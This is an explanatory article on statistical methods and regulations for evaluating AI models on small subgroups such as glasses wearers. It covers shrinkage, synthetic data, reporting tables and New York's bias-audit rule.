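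Researchers seldom know σ before a study starts. They can estimate it from a small pilot, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the pilot is very small. If a model is right 90% of the time, a pilot with two wearers will give two identical results 82% of the time. The estimated variation is then zero, and researchers following a simple rule would recruit no more wearers.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes a way to address this problem. After each observation, the method draws a plausible variance for each group at random, from a range that is wide when the group has few observations. It then samples next from the group where another observation would reduce the overall uncertainty most. In a test on online comments, with groups defined by how confident the model was, the method's mean squared error was about 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. Simple rules that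 treated the pilot estimates as accurate could do more than ten times worse.

But their method is designed for the overall average, so it gives little weight to a small subgroup. Anyone using it to judge glasses wearers would need to set a minimum number of wearers or leave group size out of the rule.

Testers can also decide when to stop as the results come in. With an ordinary significance test, if they check ten times at equal intervals and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, they have about a 19% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) offers a test that lets them check continually without raising the chance of a false finding.

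How many records early stopping saves depends on the size of the gap. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) examined models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The procedure checked one person's record at a time and stopped when it had enough evidence that the gap between men and women in the rate of high-income predictions was above or below 5 percentage points. On one dataset, two models each had a gap of 17 points. The procedure detected the gap in every run, after about 200 records on average instead of the full 4,000.

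The same models had gaps in recall of about 8 points, much closer to the tolerated 5, and 70% to 80% of the runs testing those gaps ended without an answer. A test that used all 3,362 relevant records was always right, but only because the researchers had defined the right answer from those same records. For a study that recruits people in batches, sequential testing could reveal a severe failure early, but measuring a modest gap would probably still take many participants.

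### Quotas in real evaluations

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, certifies programs that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. According to the Alliance's *Bias in Biometrics*, its evaluation includes at least 50 people in each skin tone, age and gender group, and measures how often a program wrongly rejects people in each group. The skin tone groups are three brackets of the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades.

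FIDO compares each group with a benchmark because the groups are small. This helps, since a fixed benchmark has no sampling error. If two groups of 50 were compared with each other instead, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 times that of either group's score.

Fifty people are still not many. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) demands that, in its general accuracy test, the upper limit of an 80% interval for the rate of wrongful rejections be below 7%, or 5% at some levels. If testers applied the 7% rule to a group of 50 people who each made one attempt, a program would pass with no rejections, which give an exact upper limit of 4.5%, but fail with one, which raises the limit to 7.6%. A program that wrongly rejects 2% of people would fail almost two-thirds of the time.

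The requirements also allow up to four fingers from one person to count as separate test subjects. A fingerprint test with 245 "subjects" could therefore involve as few as 62 people. If age or a skin condition affects all of someone's fingers, the extra fingers add little information, so a subgroup quota should count people.

Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, so skin tone can affect the reading. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended testing these devices on at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. Its newer draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends raising the minimum to 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive. Each group would then have at least 38 people, though the draft is not binding.

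Some test rules can leave out a subgroup. The European Union requires new cars to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) require at least one test driver for spot checks of these systems, and test drivers must not wear glasses unless the manufacturer allows it. A system could therefore pass the spot check without being tested on a driver wearing glasses.

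### Where quotas fall short

Quotas require many more participants when attributes are combined. Two categories for glasses, three for skin tone, four for age and two for gender make 48 combinations, and recruiting 138 people for each would require 6,624 participants. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, had a median of 308 patients per subgroup across 78 subgroups, but only 30 patients who were both Black and uninsured.

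Setting quotas for each attribute separately requires fewer people than setting one for every combination of attributes, because each person counts toward several quotas. With three groups each for skin tone and age and two for gender, 150 people could be enough to have at least 50 in every group. But the 18 combinations would have only about eight people each on average, and some might have none. For example, all the quotas could be met without anyone over 60 who has dark skin.

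Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating a model on as many known groups as possible, which is a reasonable way to search for problems. But *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) shows that when a subgroup is very small, it is hard to reject the claim that the model is fair. Researchers therefore have to choose a few combinations of groups to recruit for. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) advises choosing them before the test, based on the decisions at stake rather than the data available.

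A quota can also be filled with people who don't represent the subgroup. Researchers who recruit glasses wearers through an optician may get people with unusually strong prescriptions, and those who pay students to fill the last places may get mostly young people with thin frames. Reweighting by whether people wear glasses can't fix this, because it changes only how much the wearers count as a group. When a sample doesn't match the intended users, Singh and colleagues advise researchers to limit their conclusions to the population they sampled. Separate quotas within the group for lens strength or frame type would help, but they would add still more cells to fill.

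Finally, researchers can't fill a quota without knowing who belongs to the subgroup. Few people mind saying whether they wear glasses, but many may hesitate to tell a company testing software their ethnicity or whether they have a medical condition. Screening also collects this information from people who never take part. In the earlier example, about 1,660 people would answer the question and 276 would be tested, so the researchers should delete the answers of everyone who wasn't selected once the places are full.

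Belopolsky and Perdreau avoided the question by having software detect glasses in the video, but this still creates a record about each person, and that record can be wrong. Publishing results for very small subgroups can also expose individuals. The published score for glasses wearers in the Korean test set comes from a single student, and anyone who knows who took part may be able to identify that student.

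## Can statistical models or synthetic images make up for missing participants?

Suppose a model is right for one of four people with glasses (25%) and for about 90% of the people in every other subgroup. Four people are very weak evidence of the model's accuracy for people with glasses in general. An analyst who can't recruit more of them might combine this result with those from other subgroups, or generate synthetic images of people with glasses.

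### Pulling a score toward other groups

*Shrinkage* means pulling a subgroup's noisy estimate toward a value predicted from other groups. One way to do it is to use the Beta calculation for a single group, but with a prior that comes from the other groups. A Beta(90, 10) prior counts as 100 imaginary people, 90 of them right. Adding the four wearers gives

(90 + 1) / (100 + 4) = 87.5%.

A Beta(9, 1) prior has the same average but counts as only ten people, so the estimate is 10/14, or 71%.

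The Beta(90, 10) prior implies that the true accuracies of different groups have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and Beta(9, 1) implies 9. An analyst can estimate this spread from the other groups. But if those groups differ only by age or gender, their spread is a poor guide to how much glasses affect accuracy.

Shrinkage helps a lot when the model performs about as well on the small group as on others. If the true accuracy for wearers is 85%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 18 points for a raw score from four people and 6 points for the Beta(9, 1) estimate. But if the true accuracy is 50%, the estimate has a larger typical error than the raw score, 29 points compared with 25. It also averages 79%, which makes the model look much better than it is.

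The strong prior can also hide evidence of poor performance. A model that was right for 90% of wearers would get at most one of four right in fewer than one in 250 tests. Yet the estimate with the strong prior is still 87.5%. If the model were right for only a quarter of wearers, it would take more than 160 of them to bring the estimate below 50%, compared with more than 16 for the weaker prior.

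The case for shrinkage rests on a 1961 result by the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein. Under simple assumptions, shrinking three or more estimates lowers their total squared error on average. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for one unusual group can get worse. Shrinking toward the groups' own average carries this guarantee only with at least four groups, and a comparison of wearers with everyone else has two.

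Shrinkage has a good record in medicine. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance includes it for drug trials, and that evidence from identical late-stage trials suggests it can predict results better than separate estimates. This supports using shrinkage when subgroups mostly resemble one another. The case is weaker for people who wear glasses, because there is a physical reason to expect glasses to cause errors.

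### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues use more information than a single average. They predict each group's score from its attributes, so their estimate for Hispanic women over 80, of whom their test set had six, also draws on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The model is

predicted score = constant + effects of each attribute + an effect specific to the group + effects of other characteristics.

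For 32 groups of diabetes patients, it has 32 group-specific effects, ten for gender, age and ethnicity, and seven for characteristics such as earlier hospital visits. With so many terms it could reproduce every raw score exactly, noise included. To prevent this, the researchers use a method called the *lasso*, which chooses the effects that minimize

sum over groups of (predicted score − raw score)² / variance of the raw score + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the effects.

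Dividing by the variance gives less weight to small groups. The variance is hard to estimate from six patients, so the researchers assume it equals a shared constant divided by the group's size. The number λ sets how heavily the method penalizes an effect. At zero, the method returns the raw scores, and at a very high value it gives every group the same score. The researchers use cross-validation to choose a value in between.

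The lasso sets many effects to exactly zero. A failure unique to one group can appear only in that group's own effect, which stays nonzero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. With six patients, even a large effect may be set to zero.

The penalty deliberately biases these estimates, so ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow. The researchers therefore fit a second model that penalizes only the effects the lasso dropped, and use a form of bootstrap to calculate intervals. These intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than standard ones. At best, that is like having about 50% more people, so six patients would give about as much precision as roughly nine.

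To measure accuracy, Herlihy and colleagues treated scores on 73,988 hospital admissions as the true values and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions from them. For groups of 25 or fewer, structured regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, across six performance measures. Two simpler shrinkage methods did nearly as well. These results are averages over many groups, so they don't show how well structured regression handles a group that doesn't fit the pattern.

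A goodness-of-fit test can sometimes reveal such a group. It compares a model that adds up the effects of separate attributes with one that also includes effects of combinations. Both models leave out the 32 group-specific effects, since including them would make the fit perfect. In artificial data where age and ethnicity had a combined effect, the test detected it (p = 0.002). But the test also found a combined effect in data where the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses.

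The test can easily miss a bad assumption when there are few people. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in how often the diabetes model missed patients who needed care, but they attributed this to small samples rather than equal performance. They also studied speech recognition in 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers. Treating the snippets as independent gave strong evidence of a combined effect of race and gender, but averaging by speaker first did not. The method also pulled the error rates for Black men, which were the highest, toward the average, especially in the analysis by speaker.

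The test works for glasses only if the analyst includes them in the model. A model with terms only for age and gender can fit well and still give no information about people who wear glasses.

### SureMap and other clients' data

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build a similar model with a different kind of penalty. They treat each group's raw score as its true score plus normally distributed noise, with a variance that is inversely proportional to the group's size. They then assume that

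true score = overall level + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of the combination,

where each kind of effect comes from a normal distribution centered on zero. If the effects of age vary widely, the method shrinks differences between age groups less.

SureMap chooses these spreads with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates squared error without using the true scores. The formula adds the squared distance between the estimates and the raw scores to a term that grows with how strongly the estimates respond to those scores. This avoids setting aside part of an already small test set for tuning. But all combinations share one spread, so if nearly all of them follow the general pattern, that spread will be small and the method will pull a single exception toward the pattern.

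SureMap was more accurate than structured regression and simpler methods, especially for small groups, in tests on diabetes records and on a language model's predictions of people's income. On speech recordings, it did about as well as a James–Stein-type method. The true scores in these comparisons came from groups with at least 40 people or records in the full data.

The method is more promising for combining tests by several organizations that use the same model. Each organization shares only its group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance. Khodak and colleagues trained a model on census data from California and tested it in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. When each place had a tenth of its data, sharing typically halved the error of the estimates and reduced it in all but two places. Sharing helped even with only two organizations.

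For people who wear glasses, this can avoid the main problem with shrinkage. If another university has tested the same attention model on 100 wearers, a college with four can pull its estimate toward the score for those wearers instead of the score for people without glasses. The estimate would then still reflect a failure that affects wearers everywhere, but it could hide one specific to the college, perhaps caused by the lamps in its study rooms.

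Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased toward "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. They advise readers to also check confidence intervals, but an interval that relies on the same assumptions can miss an unusual group too.

### When people are plentiful but labels are not

Sometimes a subgroup has enough people but too few labels. A company might have video of 400 students with glasses but know for only 40 of them whether their minds had wandered. *Prediction-powered inference* combines cheap automatic labels for everyone with true labels for a random sample:

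estimate = average automatic score for all 400 + average of (true score − automatic score) for the 40.

Suppose the automatic labels show that the attention model is right for 85% of all 400 students and for 90% of the 40 who also have true labels. If the true labels show that it is right for only 75% of those 40, the automatic labels overstate its accuracy by 15 points, and the corrected estimate for all 400 is 70%.

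Prediction-powered inference corrects for an automatic labeler's errors, but an inaccurate labeler adds little precision. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that, with the best weighting, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between automatic and true scores. A correlation of 0.4 reduces the variance by 16%, and one of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

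They also propose a method that uses data from other groups to estimate how automatic scores relate to human ones, adjusts the wearers' automatic scores accordingly, and then corrects the result with the wearers' own true labels. Simply averaging the corrections across groups would be biased if, for example, reflections caused more automatic labeling errors for wearers. With the proposed method, differences between groups reduce precision but don't introduce bias. However, its guarantees hold for large samples, so they offer little protection with four labels.

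*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) adds shrinkage to prediction-powered estimates. It tests seven estimators on a language model's answers to 9,324 questions of 34 types, using a tenth of the questions, or about 27 per type. Scoring each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. The best method reduced this to 5.9 by using how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which question types belonged to the same benchmark. Pulling the scores toward a common average without this information barely helped. This suggests that shrinkage needs a good predictor of each group's score, which for glasses would have to be something like a measure of glare.

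A poor predictor can increase the error. Using a single weak model's answers as automatic labels, without adjusting their weight, raised the typical error to more than 10 points. The researchers therefore recommend comparing methods on held-out data and provide a score for doing so. The score combines the errors of all the groups, so a method can get the best score while being badly wrong about one of them.

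The people who receive true labels also have to be a random sample. Kawano and colleagues simulated a test of chatbots in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to be labeled. Collecting more labels made the estimates look more precise but didn't remove the bias. Adding unlabeled video can't remove this kind of bias either.

Some other methods use no labels from the people of interest and estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) tested two of these methods on models trained with American cancer records and applied to British patients. The methods' accuracy estimates were wrong by 20 and 25 percentage points on average. Confidence would also be a poor guide to the accuracy of a tracker like OpenFace, because its confidence can be high when its output is wrong.

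### Artificial records

Van Breugel and colleagues propose 3S Testing, which scores a system on artificial records of people in small groups. They train a generative model on the real test set and use it to produce as many records for each small group as the largest group has. The method is for tables, such as patient or bank records, not images.

The generator has no new information about the small group. It can learn a relationship from everyone's records, such as how education relates to income, and apply it to that group. This is another form of borrowing, and it can fail in the same way if the relationship is different in the small group.

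For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the method's estimates were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for scores from the real test data. But this comparison included only groups with at least 100 records, so it doesn't show that the method works for a group of four.

In a separate experiment with fewer than ten records per group, the estimates were close to the truth, but the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide. Van Breugel and colleagues considered that too uncertain to rely on and advised collecting more data. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they come from differences between generators trained on the same records, which resemble run-to-run spread. By comparison, a Wilson interval for eight correct answers out of ten is 45 points wide. In the main experiments, though, the intervals contained the true values more often than bootstrap intervals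 did.

The choice of generator also matters a lot. For the smallest ethnic group in one dataset, the estimate was off by 1 point with the researchers' preferred generator and by 26 and 38 points with two others. Measures of how closely the artificial data resembled the real data ranked the three generators correctly, but they mostly reflect the majority's data.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, express this dependence on the generator as a formula. With unlimited data, a model's true error is at least its error on artificial data minus a term for how differently the model performs on real and artificial examples of the same kind. If the generator is poor, that term is large and the formula gives only a weak lower limit on the true error. Measuring the term for wearers would require the real wearers who are missing.

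### Adding glasses to a face

Image editing can test the effect of glasses more directly. Researchers can use software to add glasses to a photograph of someone without them, then check whether the model's answer changes. The person, pose and lighting stay the same, so a change in the answer must come from the edit.

Such pairs also give precise estimates from fewer people. Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 unedited faces. After the edit, 12 right answers become wrong and 2 wrong ones become right, so accuracy falls to 80%. The standard error of that 10-point drop is 3.6 points, compared with 5 points for two separate groups of 100 people with the same accuracies.

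But editing an image may change more than the glasses. *CounterFace* (2024), a collection of artificial face pairs for testing face recognition, uses software to reject faces with unnatural distortions, and its tests show that the results are reliable only if unintended changes are kept to a minimum. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) had people check the edited images that passed an automatic filter, judging whether the intended attribute, sex, had changed and whether others, such as hair color, had stayed the same.

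The conclusion can depend on how well the images are edited. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) measured gender bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Edits limited to a small part of the image gave results close to those from real photographs, while another editing method made CLIP look much less biased than it was.

Lenses are the hard part of adding glasses to synthetic images. *Unwarping the Lens* (Spetlik, Futschik and colleagues, 2026) used a Google image generator to produce pairs of faces with and without glasses, as training data for a program that removes glasses from video. The generated glasses showed too narrow a range of optical effects, so the researchers simulated how lenses from −6 to +1 dioptres bend light and added reflections of varying color and strength. They had to discard pairs in which the generator had changed the person's gaze, pose or identity. A test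 of attention detection would need the same care, because an edit that moves the eyes changes what the model is meant to measure.

Video is even harder. Editing each frame separately can make the image flicker, and the model might react to the flicker instead of the glasses. Reflections in real glasses also change with the page on the screen. A person who has never worn glasses won't push them up, look over the rims or lean toward the screen as some wearers do.

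The most direct comparison of artificial and real eyewear here is in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024). Tian, Wu and colleagues used a commercial app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 photographs, which reduced the accuracy of face recognition about as much as shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels. To check the app, they took photographs from an older collection and compared each person smiling with the same person in real sunglasses and in artificial ones. The recognition program gave the artificial versions higher similarity scores than the real ones.

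Tian and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the app preserves identity. It also suggests that a test with artificial sunglasses would underestimate the effect of real ones. Tian and colleagues suggest bright highlights on the real lenses may explain the difference. If so, the problem could also affect clear lenses, where reflections are a major source of trouble.

Software that removes glasses gives mixed evidence too. *ByeGlassesGAN* (2020) compared edited photographs of real wearers with photographs of the same people without glasses. Removing the glasses made the two photographs more similar, as measured by a face recognition program, in 1,335 of 1,710 pairs (78%). *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation* (2020), a study of drivers, needed software designed specifically to preserve the direction of gaze.

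Artificial glasses seem to capture part of the effect of real ones. *Face Synthesis for Eyeglass-Robust Face Recognition* (2018) found that training a recognition program on faces with added glasses made it considerably better at recognizing people in glasses. This is evidence that the images help with training, a less demanding use than measuring how often a system fails.

*CounterFace* argues that real pairs of faces that differ in only one attribute are impractical to collect at scale. That is true of age or face shape, but most people can easily take off their glasses. Recording 40 wearers with and without their own glasses would keep the advantage of pairs and include real lenses. Edited images are more useful for trying many frames on the same face, or for finding problems before recruiting anyone.

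### Could the method reveal a failure?

Analysts can check whether a method could detect a failure unique to wearers by changing every tested wearer's result to a wrong answer, rerunning the analysis, and seeing how far the estimate falls. With four wearers and the Beta(90, 10) prior, the estimate is 90.4% if the model is right about all four and 86.5% if it is wrong about all four, so testing them could hardly have changed the conclusion. With the Beta(9, 1) prior, the corresponding estimates are 93% and 64%.

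| Method | What happens if the model fails every wearer tested |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage toward people without glasses | The estimate falls only a little if there are few wearers or the prior is strong |
| Structured regression or SureMap on one test set | It can fall substantially, but only if the model includes glasses and the data outweigh the shrinkage |
| SureMap with other clients' data | It may fall only a little, but it will already be low if the model also failed the other clients' wearers |
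| Prediction-powered inference without shrinkage | It falls about as far as the wearers' raw score |
| Accuracy estimated from the model's confidence | It does not change |
| 3S Testing | It falls only as far as the generator learns the failure from the few real wearers |
| Glasses added to photographs | It does not change, because the test uses no real wearers |

Edited photographs can still reveal a failure if something the editing software draws, such as a thick glasses frame, is enough to cause it. But if the failure comes from something the software leaves out, such as a moving reflection, the model will pass the test.

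## What should a report say about subgroups it could barely test?

Readers need a subgroup's score together with the size of the test and a plain statement of whether the test was large enough to support a conclusion. If evaluators have tested only three people with glasses and can't recruit more, publishing an F1 of 24.6% on its own makes it look like a finding, while leaving it out suggests that there was nothing to report.

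### A results table for small subgroups

For each subgroup, the table should give the number of people, the number of recordings, the number of positives, the score, a 95% interval, the minimum detectable difference and a verdict. The number of people comes first because it limits how much the other figures can show. The interval should treat each person's recordings as a cluster. A plus-or-minus figure from retraining the model cannot replace this interval.

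There are three possible verdicts. A test is *adequate* if its minimum detectable difference is no larger than the gap the evaluators decided beforehand to tolerate, and *inadequate* if it is larger. A subgroup is *untested* if the test set included none of its members, or if the score is recall and the subgroup had no positives. The verdict describes the test rather than the model, so a model can fail an adequate test. Even an inadequate test can show a severe failure. If a model is wrong about all eight wearers tested, with one recording each, the upper limit of the exact interval for its accuracy is only 37%, and the report should say so.

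This table covers glasses wearers in the attention study before the researchers added glasses features. The last row covers the Korean test set for federated models.

| Test set | Wearers | Their recordings | Their positives | F1 | 95% interval | Minimum detectable difference in accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 3 | Not reported | 11 | 24.6% | Not reported | About 47 points | Inadequate |
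| Korea | 1 | Not reported | 23 | 24.2% | Not reported | Over 100 points | Inadequate |
| Germany | 2 | Not reported | 12 | 58.7% | Not reported | About 66 points | Inadequate |
| EngageNet | 4 | Not reported | 147 | 36.7% | Not reported | About 39 points | Inadequate |
| DAiSEE | 8 | Not reported | 104 | 33.5% | Not reported | About 42 points | Inadequate |
| Korea, federated | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None | None | Untested |

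Bodonhelyi and colleagues report the number of wearers and the F1 scores. The positives come from the earlier calculation based on their recall figures, and the minimum detectable differences are new estimates. They assume that the model is right 80% of the time, that the intraclass correlation is 0.3, and that everyone in a test set supplied the same number of recordings. People's individual accuracies then have a standard deviation of 22 to 24 points. For EngageNet, with four wearers and twelve others, the estimate is

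3.0 × 22.4 × √(1/4 + 1/12) = 39 points.

The multiplier is 3.0 instead of the usual 2.8 because the variation between people is estimated from only 16 of them. For Korea, with three people, it is about 14.

These estimates are rough, but large changes in the assumptions would not alter the conclusions. Even on EngageNet, if a model were right 80% of the time for other students, its accuracy for glasses wearers would have to drop to about 41% before the test had an 80% chance of detecting the gap. DAiSEE has twice as many wearers but is slightly worse for detecting a gap, because only four people without glasses are available for comparison.

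The researchers could fill most of the gaps in this table without recruiting anyone. They have published their code, and the five collections are either public or available from their owners on request. They would need to count each wearer's recordings and score each person separately. They could not calculate the interval for Korea, because there was only one wearer there.

The other four federated test sets had between two and eight wearers but no separate scores for them. Including rows for these test sets would show that the researchers had the data to make the comparison.

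The webcam study of Chiasm, which compared gaze errors and included 42 wearers, would have a better row. Its minimum detectable difference was about 0.7 cm, so the test was adequate for readers who can tolerate a gap of 1 cm but not for those who need to rule out a gap of 0.5 cm.

Readers also need details that don't fit in a table, including who decided that a person wore glasses, whether the researchers adjusted the test set by hand, and which subgroups they chose before seeing the results. Barocas and colleagues argue that documenting such choices, and the trade-offs behind them, helps others interpret an evaluation.

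### Leaving out, merging or publishing

A report has good reason to leave out the score of a very small group. A score like the one for the single Korean wearer can expose that student, and readers lose little without it because it is nearly useless as a guide to other wearers.

But deleting one number often doesn't hide it. Suppose a report gives an accuracy of 78% on 241 recordings and 82% on the 161 from people without glasses. The other 80 recordings must then have an accuracy of

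(0.78 × 241 − 0.82 × 161) / 80 = 70%.

To protect the wearer, the report would have to leave out the score for the other students as well, or round the figures heavily. The table above has the same problem, because anyone can work out the wearers' positives from published recall figures.

Leaving out a subgroup's whole row does more harm than leaving out only its score, because readers then can't tell whether the group did well or was never tested. If privacy is the concern, the report can keep the row and say "fewer than five people, score withheld", with the verdict "inadequate".

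Merging small groups produces a steadier score, but that score may be wrong for every group in it. If a model is right 50% of the time for six people in thick glasses and 95% of the time for 14 people with beards, an "other" group of all 20 would have an expected accuracy of 81.5%, which is far too high for the first group and too low for the second. Merging makes more sense for groups on which the model is likely to make the same kind of error, such as people with thick frames and people with very thick frames. Evaluators should decide whether to merge before they see the scores.

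If a report publishes every score, someone may quote one without its interval. A journalist could truthfully write that the attention model's F1 was ten points higher for Korean students with glasses than for those without, and few readers would guess that the group with glasses was a single student. For simple scores like accuracy, it helps to give counts instead of percentages, because readers can see that "three of four" comes from a small sample but can't tell the sample size from "75%".

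The best default seems to be to publish the count, the interval and the verdict for each subgroup, and to withhold the score where it could expose someone. People may misquote the numbers, but readers can check a misquoted number against the table, whereas they have no way to correct for a group that the report leaves out.

### What meval does with small groups

Software can automate much of this. Sutariya and Petersen released meval, a toolbox for medical imaging, in December 2025. The user supplies a table of predictions, true labels and attributes such as age or scanner type, and meval produces an interactive report with scores and intervals for each subgroup and combination of subgroups. It doesn't need access to the model.

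The user sets a minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine. The minimum is convenient, but it can remove the groups that need scrutiny. A minimum of ten people would exclude the wearers in all five attention test sets. If the table has one line per recording, a minimum of ten lines would probably keep the single Korean wearer, who supplied about 80 recordings. The minimum therefore has to count people, and the report should list the groups that fell below it.

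The toolbox limits the number of significance tests by comparing each group with only one other. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, who differ on both attributes. With 48 groups, this takes 48 tests, while comparing every pair would take 1,128. It then corrects for the number of tests. But comparing only younger women with older men leaves out younger men and older women, so a gap could come from age, gender or the combination of the two.

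Its charts show the groups that rank highest on a combination of gap size and p-value. This is reasonable for finding problems, but a tiny group with an uncertain score may rank too low to appear. Developers can better identify the groups they barely tested by sorting the full results by number of people.

Sutariya and Petersen's tests show why the choice of score matters. For a skin cancer detection model, they found that accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but this seemed to come mainly from differences in how common cancer was in each subgroup. They found no significant differences in AUC. They designed their chest X-ray test set to allow comparisons between small groups. They kept one image per patient and drew 35 positive cases for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all available cases if there were fewer than 35. The resulting 1,757 images could support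 comparisons that a random sample of the same size could not.

The Wilson intervals and standard bootstrap in meval treat each row of the table as independent. This suits the X-ray test, which has one image per patient, but would make the intervals for attention detection too narrow because each person has many recordings. Users with such data could enter each person's average accuracy as one row, since meval also accepts scores that are simple averages.

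### New York's 2% rule

New York City has one of the few laws that require companies to publish results by subgroup. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

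The audits measure how often a tool favors people, rather than how often it is right. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The *impact ratio* is

selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio.

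Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give the number of applicants in the group, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for leaving out the ratio. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio with one division.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, because a very small group can distort everyone's ratios. If a tool happens to select all four people in a group, every other group is compared with that group's 100% rate. But the threshold is a percentage, while precision depends on the number of people. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of only about 2 points. In an audit of 168 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of four, because it makes up 2.4% of the total.

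The second case is an example in the city's own rule, for a tool that scores people for "culture fit". It covers 168 applicants, including four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of these men and two of these women scored above the median, so their groups' impact ratios are 1.00 and 0.67. One more woman above the median would have raised the women's ratio to 1.00. The Wilson interval for the share scoring above the median is 30% to 95% for the men and 15% to 85% for the women. The example doesn't give these intervals, and the rule doesn't require them.

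The other example, which covers 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, shows how the exemption and merging can remove a low ratio from a report. Only Native American or Alaska Native women have an impact ratio below 0.8. Of the 17 who applied, 7 were selected, which gives a ratio of 0.789. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave out the only ratio below the rule of thumb. Merging them with the 24 men of the same group gives a ratio of 0.85. If one more woman had been selected, the women's own ratio would have been 0.90. With so few people, these figures show little about how the tool treats such women, and a verdict of "inadequate" would be more informative than any of them.

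The rule sets no minimum number of people. Employers may use artificial test data if they have too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but the rule doesn't define that phrase. Statistical significance describes a result, so it is an odd way to specify how much data is enough.

### What other rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is less specific. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" and to have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system is meant for. Article 13 requires the instructions for these systems to give performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Neither article sets a minimum number of people or requires uncertainty intervals, so a developer could meet the wording by reporting a score from a handful of people.

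Medical guidelines put more emphasis on uncertainty. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, calls for confidence intervals on performance, including for key subgroups, and a justification of the study's size. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also recommends reporting subgroup results and measures of uncertainty. Neither sets a general minimum size for subgroups. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters does set minimums, but only for those devices and only by skin tone.

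Rules about demographic groups do little to help people who wear glasses, because wearing glasses is not a demographic attribute. The EU test for driver monitoring mentions glasses only in a provision that allows manufacturers to exclude them from the spot check.

### How often companies comply

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find under the New York law up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Auditors often used the 2% exemption to leave out impact ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. An earlier study of 13 audit reports, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 20% of the impact ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

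Unknown race or sex was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several they outnumbered the applicants whose details were known. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a of its n known members were selected and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

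a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x).

The city's larger example has 250 applicants whose subgroup is unknown, so the selection rate could be anything from 3% to 96% for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and from 31% to 70% for the 385 white women. Across the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. A full report therefore needs to give the number of people whose subgroup is unknown, as the New York rule requires.

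Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in others every group had the same selection rate. A table filled in this way can look complete and show perfect equality.

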